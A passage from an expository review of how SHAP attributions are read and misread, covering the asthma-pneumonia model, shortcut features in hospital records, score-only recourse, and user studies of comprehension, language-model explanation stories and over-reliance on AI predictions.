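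A chart of Shapley attributions can be misread in the same way. The interventional attributions of a linear model depend on its coefficients, so any distortion in the coefficients carries over to the chart. Causal Shapley values would add the effects of age through smoking and HIV, but they would be computed from the same distorted model. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that no single regression can avoid the problem, because it adjusts every variable for the same set of others, even though a variable that needs adjustment when estimating one effect may carry part of another. The remedy in *Reflection on modern methods* is generally to fit a different model for each cause of interest. A developer who wanted the causal effects of 20 features might therefore need 20 models, and enough knowledge of the causal graph to decide which variables go into each.

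### Asthma and pneumonia

Sometimes the missing cause is the treatment that people received. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a research project in the United States in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, but a simpler system that produced readable rules found that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true of the patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they survived more often than other patients.

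In an invented example, 10 per cent of patients have asthma. They receive intensive care and 5 per cent of them die, but 30 per cent would die without it. Of the other patients, 11 per cent die. The average risk is therefore 10.4 per cent, and in a model whose only feature is asthma, the attribution for a patient with asthma is −5.4 percentage points. The attribution is faithful to the model, and the model is right about the data. But a hospital that sent patients with asthma home because of this attribution would raise their risk of death from 5 to 30 per cent.

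The researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients, although it was less accurate than the neural networks. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but they feared that the networks contained similar patterns that nobody had found.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a model that was readable and accurate. It adds up one curve for each of 46 features and ten terms for pairs of features, and was trained on the records of 9,847 patients. It, too, gave patients with asthma a lower risk, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. In AAAS's conference summary of this work, *Intelligible Machine Learning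 for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they say they believe the neural network of the 1990s had also learned the pattern for chest pain, and another for heart disease, without anyone knowing.

Nobody used Shapley attributions in this case, because people could read the model's curves directly. But Caruana and colleagues shift each curve so that it averages zero over the training data, so without the pair terms, a curve's height at a patient's value would be that feature's interventional Shapley attribution for the log-odds of death. Shapley attributions might also have exposed the asthma pattern in a neural network, but they would have been just as unsuitable as a guide to treatment.

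Finding the pattern is easier than correcting it. An expert can delete the asthma term, but the model then assigns asthma no added risk, when the risk without intensive care is much higher. Because most asthma patients in the data got that care, the data contain little information about how much higher the risk is. Leaving asthma out and retraining might not help either, because the model could learn the same pattern from related features such as wheezing. Whether the model needs correcting depends on its use. Caruana (2022) calls the original model good for health insurers, who need to predict deaths under the care patients actually get, but says it needs repair before it can guide treatment.

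### Shortcuts in hospital records

Records of care can predict an outcome even when they contain no information about the body. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each type of laboratory test, they compared how well the result and the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the last such test) predicted survival three years later. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of the 174 tests they compared.

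For example, 85.4 per cent of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am were alive three years later. Patients tested at 4 pm had higher survival rates even when their counts were abnormal, at 93.0 per cent for low counts and 91.4 per cent for high ones. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient. The hour of the test therefore reflects what the doctor already suspected, and as Agniel and colleagues note, it doesn't affect anyone's health.

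They make a similar point about the white cell count, which in a bacterial infection is only a sign of the bacteria that make the patient ill. Neither the count nor the hour of the test causes the illness, but a doctor would regard them very differently. The count is relevant to medicine because it is evidence about the patient's body, and it would mean much the same in another hospital, whereas the hour is evidence about the hospital's routines, and its meaning could change with a new night shift. So someone checking an attribution needs to ask both whether changing a feature would change the outcome and whether the feature is the kind of evidence an expert would accept. Features that are not causes can be enough to make a diagnosis but not to choose a treatment.

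A model that relies on the hospital's routines is using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Image models can use shortcuts too. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, and the machine prints a label in the corner of each image. A model can then predict serious disease from the label without using the part of the image that shows the lungs. It would do well on new images from the same hospital but badly at a hospital with different labels.

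Accurate attributions are valuable here because they are faithful to the model. If most of the credit for a diagnosis goes to the corner of the picture, a radiologist can see at once that something is wrong. In the renewal simulation, plots of SHAP values first showed the strange pattern in the bug reports, which the company's business staff could then explain. Developers can also test for a suspected shortcut directly. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* warns that sicker patients have more tests, and uses control analyses to measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to its model's predictions.

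But readers will notice a shortcut in an attribution only if the attribution seems odd to them. Nobody in the renewal example would have been surprised to learn that advertising wins customers, and Dillon and colleagues say the company might well have discovered its mistake only after spending the money.

### Advice that improves only the score

People who get a bad decision from a model often want to know what they could do to get a better one. Researchers call such actions recourse. In their credit study, Chen and colleagues judged these actions only by their effect on the model's score, which can improve without any change in the real risk.

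This can happen even in a simple case. Suppose an applicant's true risk of default is the sum of debt and financial trouble, both measured from the average, and the lender can't observe the trouble. People in trouble apply for more loans, so the lender uses the number of recent applications as a sign of it. If half of the variation in applications comes from trouble and the rest is chance, the best possible model is

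$$f=\text{debt}+0.5\times\text{applications}.$$

An applicant with a debt of 1 and 2 applications above the average has a score of 2. Debt and applications are independent and neither affects the other, so all three value functions attribute 1 to debt and 1 to applications.

| Action | New score | Expected true risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Bring debt down to average | 1 | 1 |
| Bring applications down to average | 1 | 2 |

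Paying off debt and applying for fewer loans look equally good in the attributions and improve the score equally, but only paying off debt makes the applicant a safer borrower. Applying for fewer loans hides a symptom of financial trouble without fixing it.

Causal recourse uses a causal graph to predict the effects of an action, so it can identify useful actions that an interventional attribution misses. For example, when missed payments raise debt through fees, their interventional attribution is 0, but keeping up with payments as well as the average borrower would have cut the applicant's score from 1 to 0.2. However, a graph that covers only the features and the score can't show whether an action makes default less likely or only makes the application look better. The graph would also have to cover default and its causes, including the financial trouble that the lender can't observe.

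The difference matters to both the lender and the applicants. Dillon and colleagues note that a predictive model relies on people continuing to behave as they did in the training data, and advice based on its attributions gives them a reason to behave differently. If the lender approves applicants who lowered their scores from 2 to 1 by making fewer applications, those applicants will default as often as people with a score of 2 used to, and some will end up worse off than if the lender had refused them.

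## Whether people understand Shapley explanations

An attribution can mislead people about causes only if they interpret it causally. Researchers have tested how data scientists and people with no technical training interpret explanations, although some of the most relevant experiments used explanations other than SHAP. In the studies that did use SHAP, few participants could say what the numbers measured, and many overestimated how well they understood the model.

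### Data scientists

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people who build models for a living. They first asked six data scientists what commonly goes wrong with data and models, then planted those problems in a set of census records. A model would use the records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at age 38.

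Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and answered questions that led them towards each problem. Five used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, so people can read the curves directly. Only four of the eleven noticed anything odd about age 38. Three noticed that education appeared in two columns, which can split its credit and make it look less important. On average they found about two and a half of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

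One SHAP user checked the pattern with a statistical test, found that its result for age matched SHAP's, and concluded "All's good!" But the records were wrong. The model had learned from them, and SHAP showed what the model had learned, so a test on the same records could not reveal the error.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, again using either SHAP or a GAM. About half saw doctored plots, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the others did, so they were paying some attention to the plots. But they were about as confident in the explanations, no more likely to voice suspicions, and about as willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, roughly two thirds rated the model's readiness highly.

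Some participants made up stories to fit the plots. One person who saw doctored SHAP plots wrote that the features pointing to a high income made "actual sense". Another, who saw genuine plots, thought the model was right to rate widowed people as more likely to be high earners because "they are more likely to inherit assets". The SHAP values gave no evidence for this causal claim about the world.

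Although everyone had access to a tutorial, only 5.6 per cent could accurately describe the score axis on an explanation of a single prediction, and 1.9 per cent could do so for the plots that covered the whole dataset. More than half did not understand the single-prediction axis at all. People often mistook the score for the model's prediction or the person's actual income group. These figures combine the two tools, so the rate for SHAP alone could be higher or lower. GAM users read their plots more accurately and with less effort than SHAP users, but part of the difference may come from the models, since each tool explained a different one.

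People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the plots somewhat more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues call the link between experience and lower confidence strong, but the correlations they report are weak (−0.17 for confidence in the explanations and −0.27 for confidence in the model).

### Feeling that one understands

Psychologists have found that people tend to think they understand how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it, an effect called the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP values produce the same illusion in people with little or no training in AI.

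The participants played the role of private lenders on a lending website. Each saw a table of 16 loan requests, with a model's predicted risk of default for each. Red shading marked the facts about a borrower that raised the prediction, and blue shading marked those that lowered it. Participants could point at a cell to see the exact SHAP value. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32 per cent. Participants could also view new borrowers, or invent one and see what the model predicted.

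Forty people did this on a video call with a moderator, and another 107 did it alone online. They rated their own understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew the effects of individual values and possible interactions between them.

| When they rated themselves | With a moderator | Alone online |
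|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the model's prediction for a new borrower would fall into, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Someone guessing at random would get 1.9 right on average. The moderated group got 2.9 right and the online group 2.7. After seeing these results, the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any SHAP values.

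Everyone who took the test had seen SHAP values, so the study cannot show whether the values made people's predictions better or worse. The overconfidence also cannot all be attributed to SHAP, because people in the online group already rated their understanding above the middle of the scale when they had seen only predictions. But SHAP values did increase people's sense of understanding, and the test scores give little support for a high rating.

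Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and their remarks suggest where they went wrong. One decided that credit history affected every prediction independently of the other features, then found a borrower for whom this wasn't true. Some assumed that a feature's effect always ran in one direction, and called the model illogical when the effect of the number of dependants did not. Others remembered rules, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that gender also mattered. All six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. A SHAP value averages over interactions, so a reader has to piece them together from many cases. Kumar and colleagues' residuals would at least have flagged these interactions.

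Chromik and colleagues suggest building this kind of self-test into explanation tools. Most participants (85 per cent of those with a moderator and 69 per cent of those online) said that the procedure helped them judge their own understanding. Asking people to write down how the model works may not be enough, because it significantly lowered their ratings of their understanding only in the moderated group. That group had spent almost ten minutes exploring the table, compared with less than four minutes for the online group.

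### Inferring what an explanation leaves out

People can also understand an explanation correctly and then infer something that it does not cover. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), 200 laypeople answered questions about information that different explanations contained and information that they left out. People were especially likely to over-interpret the explanations that were easiest to understand, including feature importance, and they tended to be overconfident when they did so.

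The importance scores in that study came from a model's coefficients or from Gini impurity, which measures how well a feature's splits in a decision tree separate the outcomes. Because these scores were not Shapley values, the result applies to SHAP only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because a SHAP bar chart also gives a number for each feature, and readers could use it in the same way to infer what would happen if a feature changed.

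*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes adding a second explanation to correct the likely misreading of the first. For example, the two lenders whose models gave an applicant the same attribution of 1/12 could each also state how a small rise in the feature would change the score. If the rise would lower the score, the applicant would know not to treat the positive attribution as advice to raise the feature.

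However, counterfactual explanations like the added sentence, which describe how a model's output would differ if an input were different, can cause a misreading of their own.

### Beliefs about causes

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, provide the most direct evidence that an explanation of a model can change what people believe about the world. They tested counterfactual explanations, not Shapley values.

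In their first experiment, 93 people imagined advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary, and considered nine factors. Some could plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree, or result from one, such as a penthouse apartment. Others, such as an office plant, seem unrelated to salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also read an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

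For each factor, people rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected employees with it to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary. The first question measures belief in a correlation, and the second measures belief in a cause. The group that read the explanations was more willing to recommend the changes than either other group, but its expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw only the prediction.

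Unlike the prediction alone, the explanations also showed people the direction of each relation, so it is important to compare the two questions. If people had only learned that plant owners earn more, their answers to the first question should have risen too. The effect was small, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in the answers, and was absent for the degree and for the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already considered good ways to raise a salary.

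A second experiment with 271 people replicated the result and tested a warning. Some participants read that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause one, and that the explanations described those correlations. They saw this warning on its own page and a reminder before answering the questions. Among participants who read the explanations, the warning reduced willingness to recommend the changes to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction.

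The warning may not have removed all of the system's influence. In this second experiment, people who saw only the prediction, with no warning, were already more willing to recommend the changes than people who heard nothing about AI. A general warning also doesn't help people tell which factors are real causes. In Dillon and colleagues' simulated subscription company, it would have given people the same reason to doubt that the regional economy affected renewals, which it did, as to doubt that bug reports did, which they did not.

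It is unclear how much of this applies to Shapley values. A counterfactual explanation describes Tom with an office plant, which almost suggests buying him one, whereas an attribution describes no change, so its effect could be weaker. But the data scientist who explained why widowed people earn more did so without any such suggestion. Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to affect people at least as much in subjects they know less about than salaries, which could include medicine.

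### Stories written by language models

Because SHAP charts are hard to read, several researchers have tried putting them into words. Chromik argues in *Making SHAP Rap* (2021) that charts leave the interpretation to the user, which even machine-learning experts find difficult, and that adding text can help. Language models have made such text easy to produce.

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a dataset, an explanation of how SHAP works, the model's prediction and whether it was right, and a table of one case's feature values and SHAP values. They asked for a "plausible, fluent story" about why the model could have made the prediction. The story had to focus on the features with the largest SHAP values, be at most eight sentences long and end with a summary. The cases included football teams,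 school pupils and loan applicants.

More than 90 per cent of the general audience the researchers surveyed found the stories convincing, and 83 per cent of data scientists said they were likely to use them to explain predictions to such an audience. But only the data scientists saw the SHAP values. The general audience saw just the story and a description of the features, so they could not check whether the story matched the values. Their answers show that GPT-4 writes persuasively, but not whether its account of the model is right.

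In another survey, which tested comprehension, laypeople played bank employees and answered four questions twice, once with a SHAP plot and once with a story, each time about a different applicant. They answered correctly significantly more often with the stories. This is good evidence that prose helps people take in what a SHAP explanation contains, such as which features counted most. But one of the questions asked how the model's decision would probably change if two features rose or fell. SHAP values alone cannot answer that question, as the example of the two lenders with equal attributions showed. A reader can still answer it correctly by relying on common sense about credit, but only if the model's behavior matches it.

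Asking the language model for a plausible story also encourages it to add reasons why a feature matters, when SHAP values only measure how much credit each feature gets. Suppose a language model receives the observational attributions from the credit example, 0.6 for debt and 0.4 for missed payments. It might write that the applicant's missed payments show trouble managing money, which makes default more likely. The lender's model ignores missed payments, and the attributions don't show what makes people default, but most readers would find the explanation reasonable.

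Researchers who evaluate these stories know about the problem. *How good is my story?* (2024) distinguishes faithfulness, which is accuracy about how the model works, from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to its user. It puts assumptions that a language model adds, and that nobody can check against the SHAP values, in a separate category. It explores measures for these assumptions such as perplexity, which is low for text that a language model can easily predict. Low perplexity is weak evidence that an assumption is true, because familiar claims are predictable even in cases where they are false. The claim that advertising wins customers would probably have low perplexity, even though it was false for the subscription company.

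Checking the parts of a story that do come from the SHAP values is not fully reliable either. *Explingo* (2024) describes a system in which one language model writes the story and another grades it. The stories were of high quality and cost less than half a cent each to write and grade. At that price, a lender could send one to every applicant without any employee having read it. But comparative words such as "larger" and complex subjects could lead the grader to give wrong scores. The paper concludes that without a very accurate grader, it may be hard to trust the stories in high-risk settings.

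Martens and colleagues expect better language models to improve on their results. Better models will probably make fewer mistakes in reporting the numbers and write more convincingly. They could also use background knowledge of a subject to warn that a feature is unlikely to be a cause, if prompted to do that instead of telling a plausible story. But the table of SHAP values would still not show which features are causes. A useful test would be to scramble the SHAP values before giving them to the language model, as Kaur and colleagues did with the names on their plots. If readers found the resulting stories just as convincing, the high ratings would be very weak evidence that people had understood the model.

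### Telling readers which value function they have

A reader who understood SHAP perfectly would still need to know which value function produced the numbers. Kaur et al., Chromik et al. and Martens et al. did not test whether telling people this changes what they conclude. The choice can affect readers even if nobody mentions it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* found that it affected analysts' confidence.

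Researchers can overlook the issue too. Chromik and colleagues write that SHAP guarantees a value of zero to feature values with no effect on the model's prediction. Under the observational rule, however, a feature the model ignores can get a nonzero value, as the credit example showed. A participant who relied on that claim and saw a SHAP value of 0.4 for missed payments would have had good reason to conclude, wrongly, that the model used them.

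The credit example could be turned into an experiment. All participants would see the attributions of 0.6 and 0.4, and half would also read that a feature can get credit for what it reveals about the score even if the model never uses it. Participants would then be asked whether correcting an error in the missed-payments entry would change the score, and the correct answer is no. A technical label such as "observational" would probably not help many people, given how few data scientists could describe the score axis even with a tutorial available. A plain sentence beside the numbers is more likely to help, because a similar reminder changed people's answers in Tešić and Hahn's second experiment.

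## Whether Shapley explanations make people accept wrong predictions

Someone who misreads an attribution can still make a good decision by following the model when it is right. The greater danger is that people will accept wrong predictions, which researchers call over-reliance. In experiments, SHAP values have mostly left the quality of people's decisions unchanged, and some other kinds of explanation have made people accept more wrong predictions. These results give little support to many developers' hope that explanations would reduce over-reliance, for example by helping a loan officer notice that a high risk score rests on an odd reason and overrule it.

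### Measuring over-reliance

In most experiments on reliance, participants decide each case alone, then see the model's prediction and decide again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes over-reliance as switching from a correct first decision to the model's wrong advice, and under-reliance as keeping a wrong decision despite correct advice. If the first decision already matches the advice, the experiment can't show whether the participant relied on the model.

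*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measurements, counts 20 studies that use several steps and 4 that ask for a single decision with the advice in view. The multi-step method may make over-reliance look rarer than it is in practice, because committing to an answer first can make people less likely to defer to a model. Outside studies, people often see the prediction as soon as they open a case. Some researchers therefore recommend committing to an answer first as a remedy for over-reliance.

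An experiment has to include wrong predictions and report the results for them separately, because people can accept more of a model's advice, and become more accurate, without getting better at recognising its errors. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80 per cent of the time. A loan officer who can't tell its good predictions from its bad ones accepts 70 per cent of them at random, and so is right in 62 per cent of cases. If an explanation persuades the officer to accept 90 per cent, still at random, the officer's accuracy rises to 74 per cent, but the officer now accepts 90 per cent of the wrong predictions instead of 70 per cent. If the model were right only half the time, the extra acceptance would not improve accuracy.

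Some studies don't include any wrong predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, a limitation it acknowledges, so participants who agreed with the advice more often were bound to be right more often. Other studies ask people about their trust. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* reports that 11 of 12 cardiologists thought a SHAP-based report increased trust in the model's prediction, and treats this as strong validation. But more trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, and the survey did not test whether the cardiologists would have noticed a wrong prediction.

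### Experiments with SHAP

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP helps people check alerts (cases that a model has flagged). In the first of two experiments, 102 undergraduates looked at ten people whom a model had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year. For each person, the students judged whether the classification was correct, using five facts about the person and the model's confidence score, then judged again with SHAP values added. Their accuracy was 59 per cent without SHAP and 61 per cent with it. This was not a clear effect, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5 percentage points.

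The second experiment had 57 participants, mostly graduate students, and used 13 facts about school pupils. Accuracy and mental effort again did not differ significantly, but SHAP changed what people thought about. When participants explained their decision about one pupil, 11 of the 29 who had seen SHAP values mentioned school absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who had not. For another pupil, SHAP values seemed to draw attention to paid maths classes, even though that feature's value was only −0.01.

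Some of the undergraduates used SHAP to question the model's predictions, as its developers would hope. One group saw that a person's capital gains had lowered the predicted chance of a high income, found this counter-intuitive, and mentally adjusted the model's confidence score. But such corrections did not make people noticeably more accurate overall. The accuracy figures also combine true and false alerts, so they can't show whether SHAP led people to accept more false alerts while also helping them recognise more true ones.

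*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional fraud analysts on real transactions from an online retailer. The analysts saw only transactions that the retailer's model was unsure about, and half of these were frauds. They were right 62.0 per cent of the time when they saw just the transaction, 51.0 per cent when they also saw the model's score, and 59.7 per cent when they saw the score and SHAP values. Adding SHAP values appears to have reversed most of the drop in accuracy caused by the score, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. The analysts also went through the conditions in that order, so they had more practice by the time they saw the SHAP values.

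In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. Only about 15 per cent of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the retailer's data, and the analysts could pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues mainly measured lost revenue, assuming that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the transaction and a wrongly declined sale costs 0.8 times. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an IP address. Each row of the table covers 500 transactions.

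| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 |
| Transaction and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 |
| Score and SHAP values | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding SHAP slowed them down again without significantly changing their accuracy or the revenue lost. The share of frauds caught was 11 percentage points lower with SHAP than with the score alone, but that difference is only about eight frauds and could be chance. Accuracy is also a poor measure of performance here, because an analyst who approved every transaction would have been right about 85 per cent of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in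 the table.

Neither fraud experiment measured over-reliance directly. The retailer's system automatically approves transactions with low scores and declines those with high scores, so the analysts mostly saw scores in between, which don't amount to a recommendation either way. The experiments show that SHAP didn't help experts decide, but they don't show that it made them follow bad advice.

A thesis by Orlowska comes closer to measuring over-reliance. Clinicians saw a model's predictions about whether COVID-19 patients should go home or stay in hospital, with explanations from SHAP and a second method that uses decision trees. They followed the predictions 86 per cent of the time, although only half of the predictions were correct. If each prediction was shown equally often, the clinicians must have accepted at least 72 per cent of the wrong ones, even if they accepted every correct one.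 But the figures include no comparison with clinicians who saw the predictions without explanations, who might have followed them just as often.

An early success for SHAP has the same gap. Five anaesthetists estimated the risk of low blood oxygen from records of past operations, and did better with a model's predictions and SHAP values than alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the experiment did not test the anaesthetists with the predictions but without the SHAP values, so the predictions alone could account for the improvement. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the anaesthetists scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the model and SHAP values, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model alone scored 0.81, so the anaesthetists would have done slightly better by copying its predictions.

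### Misreading an explanation or just having one

An explanation can do harm in two ways. A reader may misunderstand it, for example by seeing credit assigned to a feature the model ignores and concluding that the model uses it. The mere presence of an explanation may also make the model look competent, even if nobody reads it closely. A plain sentence about the value function could correct the misunderstanding, but it would not help someone who was reassured just by seeing a chart.

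Misreading an explanation can also do harm when the prediction is right. The pneumonia model was right about patients with asthma, and the harm would have come from treating asthma as protective. An experiment that only counts how often people accept wrong predictions would miss this harm.

The second fraud experiment used fake explanations, like placebos in a drug trial, to test the effect of merely showing an explanation. Analysts decided about as well with random or irrelevant features as with SHAP, and irrelevant features slowed them down by a similar amount. At least part of the delay therefore seems to come from having more to read, regardless of the content.

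The content of the explanations did affect how the analysts rated the available information. They rated it as high quality 64 per cent of the time with SHAP and 54 per cent with the score alone, and their ratings fell sharply for the fake explanations. So they could tell good explanations from bad ones, but this made little difference to their decisions. However, they saw SHAP before the fake explanations, and by the end they may have learned to ignore explanations.

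Other evidence also suggests that people respond to an explanation's presence and appearance. In Kaur and colleagues' study, data scientists were about as willing to deploy a model with doctored plots as with real ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging each one's content. When the model was wrong, participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1, using members of the public and medical students. Participants trusted the simpler method more, but this seemed largely because they preferred text to charts.

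A direct test would include wrong predictions and compare three groups of people: those shown only the prediction, those also shown its real SHAP values, and those shown scrambled SHAP values instead. If real and scrambled values increased acceptance of wrong predictions equally, the mere presence of an explanation would be the cause. If only the real values increased it, the cause would be their content. The fraud experiments had the right comparison groups but no clear recommendations to accept or reject, so they can't distinguish between these causes.

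### Evidence from other kinds of explanation

Larger experiments have measured over-reliance more directly, though with explanations other than SHAP. Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. In many earlier experiments the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it would improve their results. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted influential words, chosen by LIME (a method that approximates a model near a single case) or by a person. For the logic questions, the explanations were short arguments written by people.

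On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. Seeing the AI's answer and its confidence raised people's accuracy to 89 per cent, but adding highlighted words as an explanation didn't improve it further (88 per cent). The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The pattern was the same on the logic questions. But on the book reviews, explanations made people about 5 per cent more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to notice, so people learned to rely on it less.

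*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians catch AI errors in their own field. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from their records and chest X-rays. Some of the AI models whose predictions they saw were deliberately biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model.

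| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model and heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model and heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Yet they reduced the damage by only about 2 points, with an uncertainty range from 3 points worse to 7 points better. This is discouraging for anyone who expects experts to notice a shortcut as soon as an accurate explanation reveals it. A SHAP chart might do somewhat better, because a bar labelled "age" is easier to interpret than a coloured patch over a patient's spine, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test one.

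Written explanations may carry the greatest risk for people without training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 laypeople to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was wrong about two of them. The table shows how the AI changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
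|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With an explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Because the AI was usually right, the written explanations also produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. If the effects in the table stayed the same, the written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58 per cent. An average over mostly correct advice can therefore hide how a method affects the cases where a second opinion matters most. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

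Xu and colleagues' language model described images and did not receive SHAP values, but their result suggests a risk with fluent SHAP stories like those Martens and colleagues generated. Such a story can make a wrong prediction easier to believe even if it reports every SHAP value correctly.

In a separate experiment, 153 primary care doctors diagnosed harder cases, in which they had to name the skin disease themselves. Wrong suggestions from the AI hardly affected their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. Part of the reason may be that their accuracy could not fall much, since without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. But 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more often than the doctors did, which suggests that experience helps.

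The doctors also resisted much of the AI's good advice, which a test of only their resistance to bad advice would miss. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33 per cent of the time, while the AI was right about 80 per cent of the time, though the doctors often listed the correct disease second or third.

Some forms of explanation also increased acceptance in newer experiments. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when a language model added a neutral explanation than when they saw the predictions alone. Extremely persuasive explanations seemed to have less effect than neutral ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Developers therefore can't assume that a neutral tone prevents over-reliance.

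### How well people and models do together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Working together produced better results than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better.

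The laypeople in Xu and colleagues' study fit this pattern. They were right 69.7 per cent of the time alone and 75.8 per cent with AI, while the AI alone was right 83.3 per cent of the time. The AI therefore looks helpful when the baseline is people working alone, even though people using it were less accurate than the AI by itself.

The average of −0.23 compares a person and an AI working together with the better of the two alone, so it doesn't measure the effect of explanations. The effect of SHAP is the difference between decisions made with a prediction and its SHAP values and decisions made with the prediction alone. The experiments by Weerts and colleagues and by Amarasinghe and colleagues are better evidence of that effect, and both found little or no gain in accuracy. Other kinds of explanation have sometimes done no better with experts. The review *Which explainable AI methods in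 medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw an AI's predictions, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the predictions, but the second gain was not significant.

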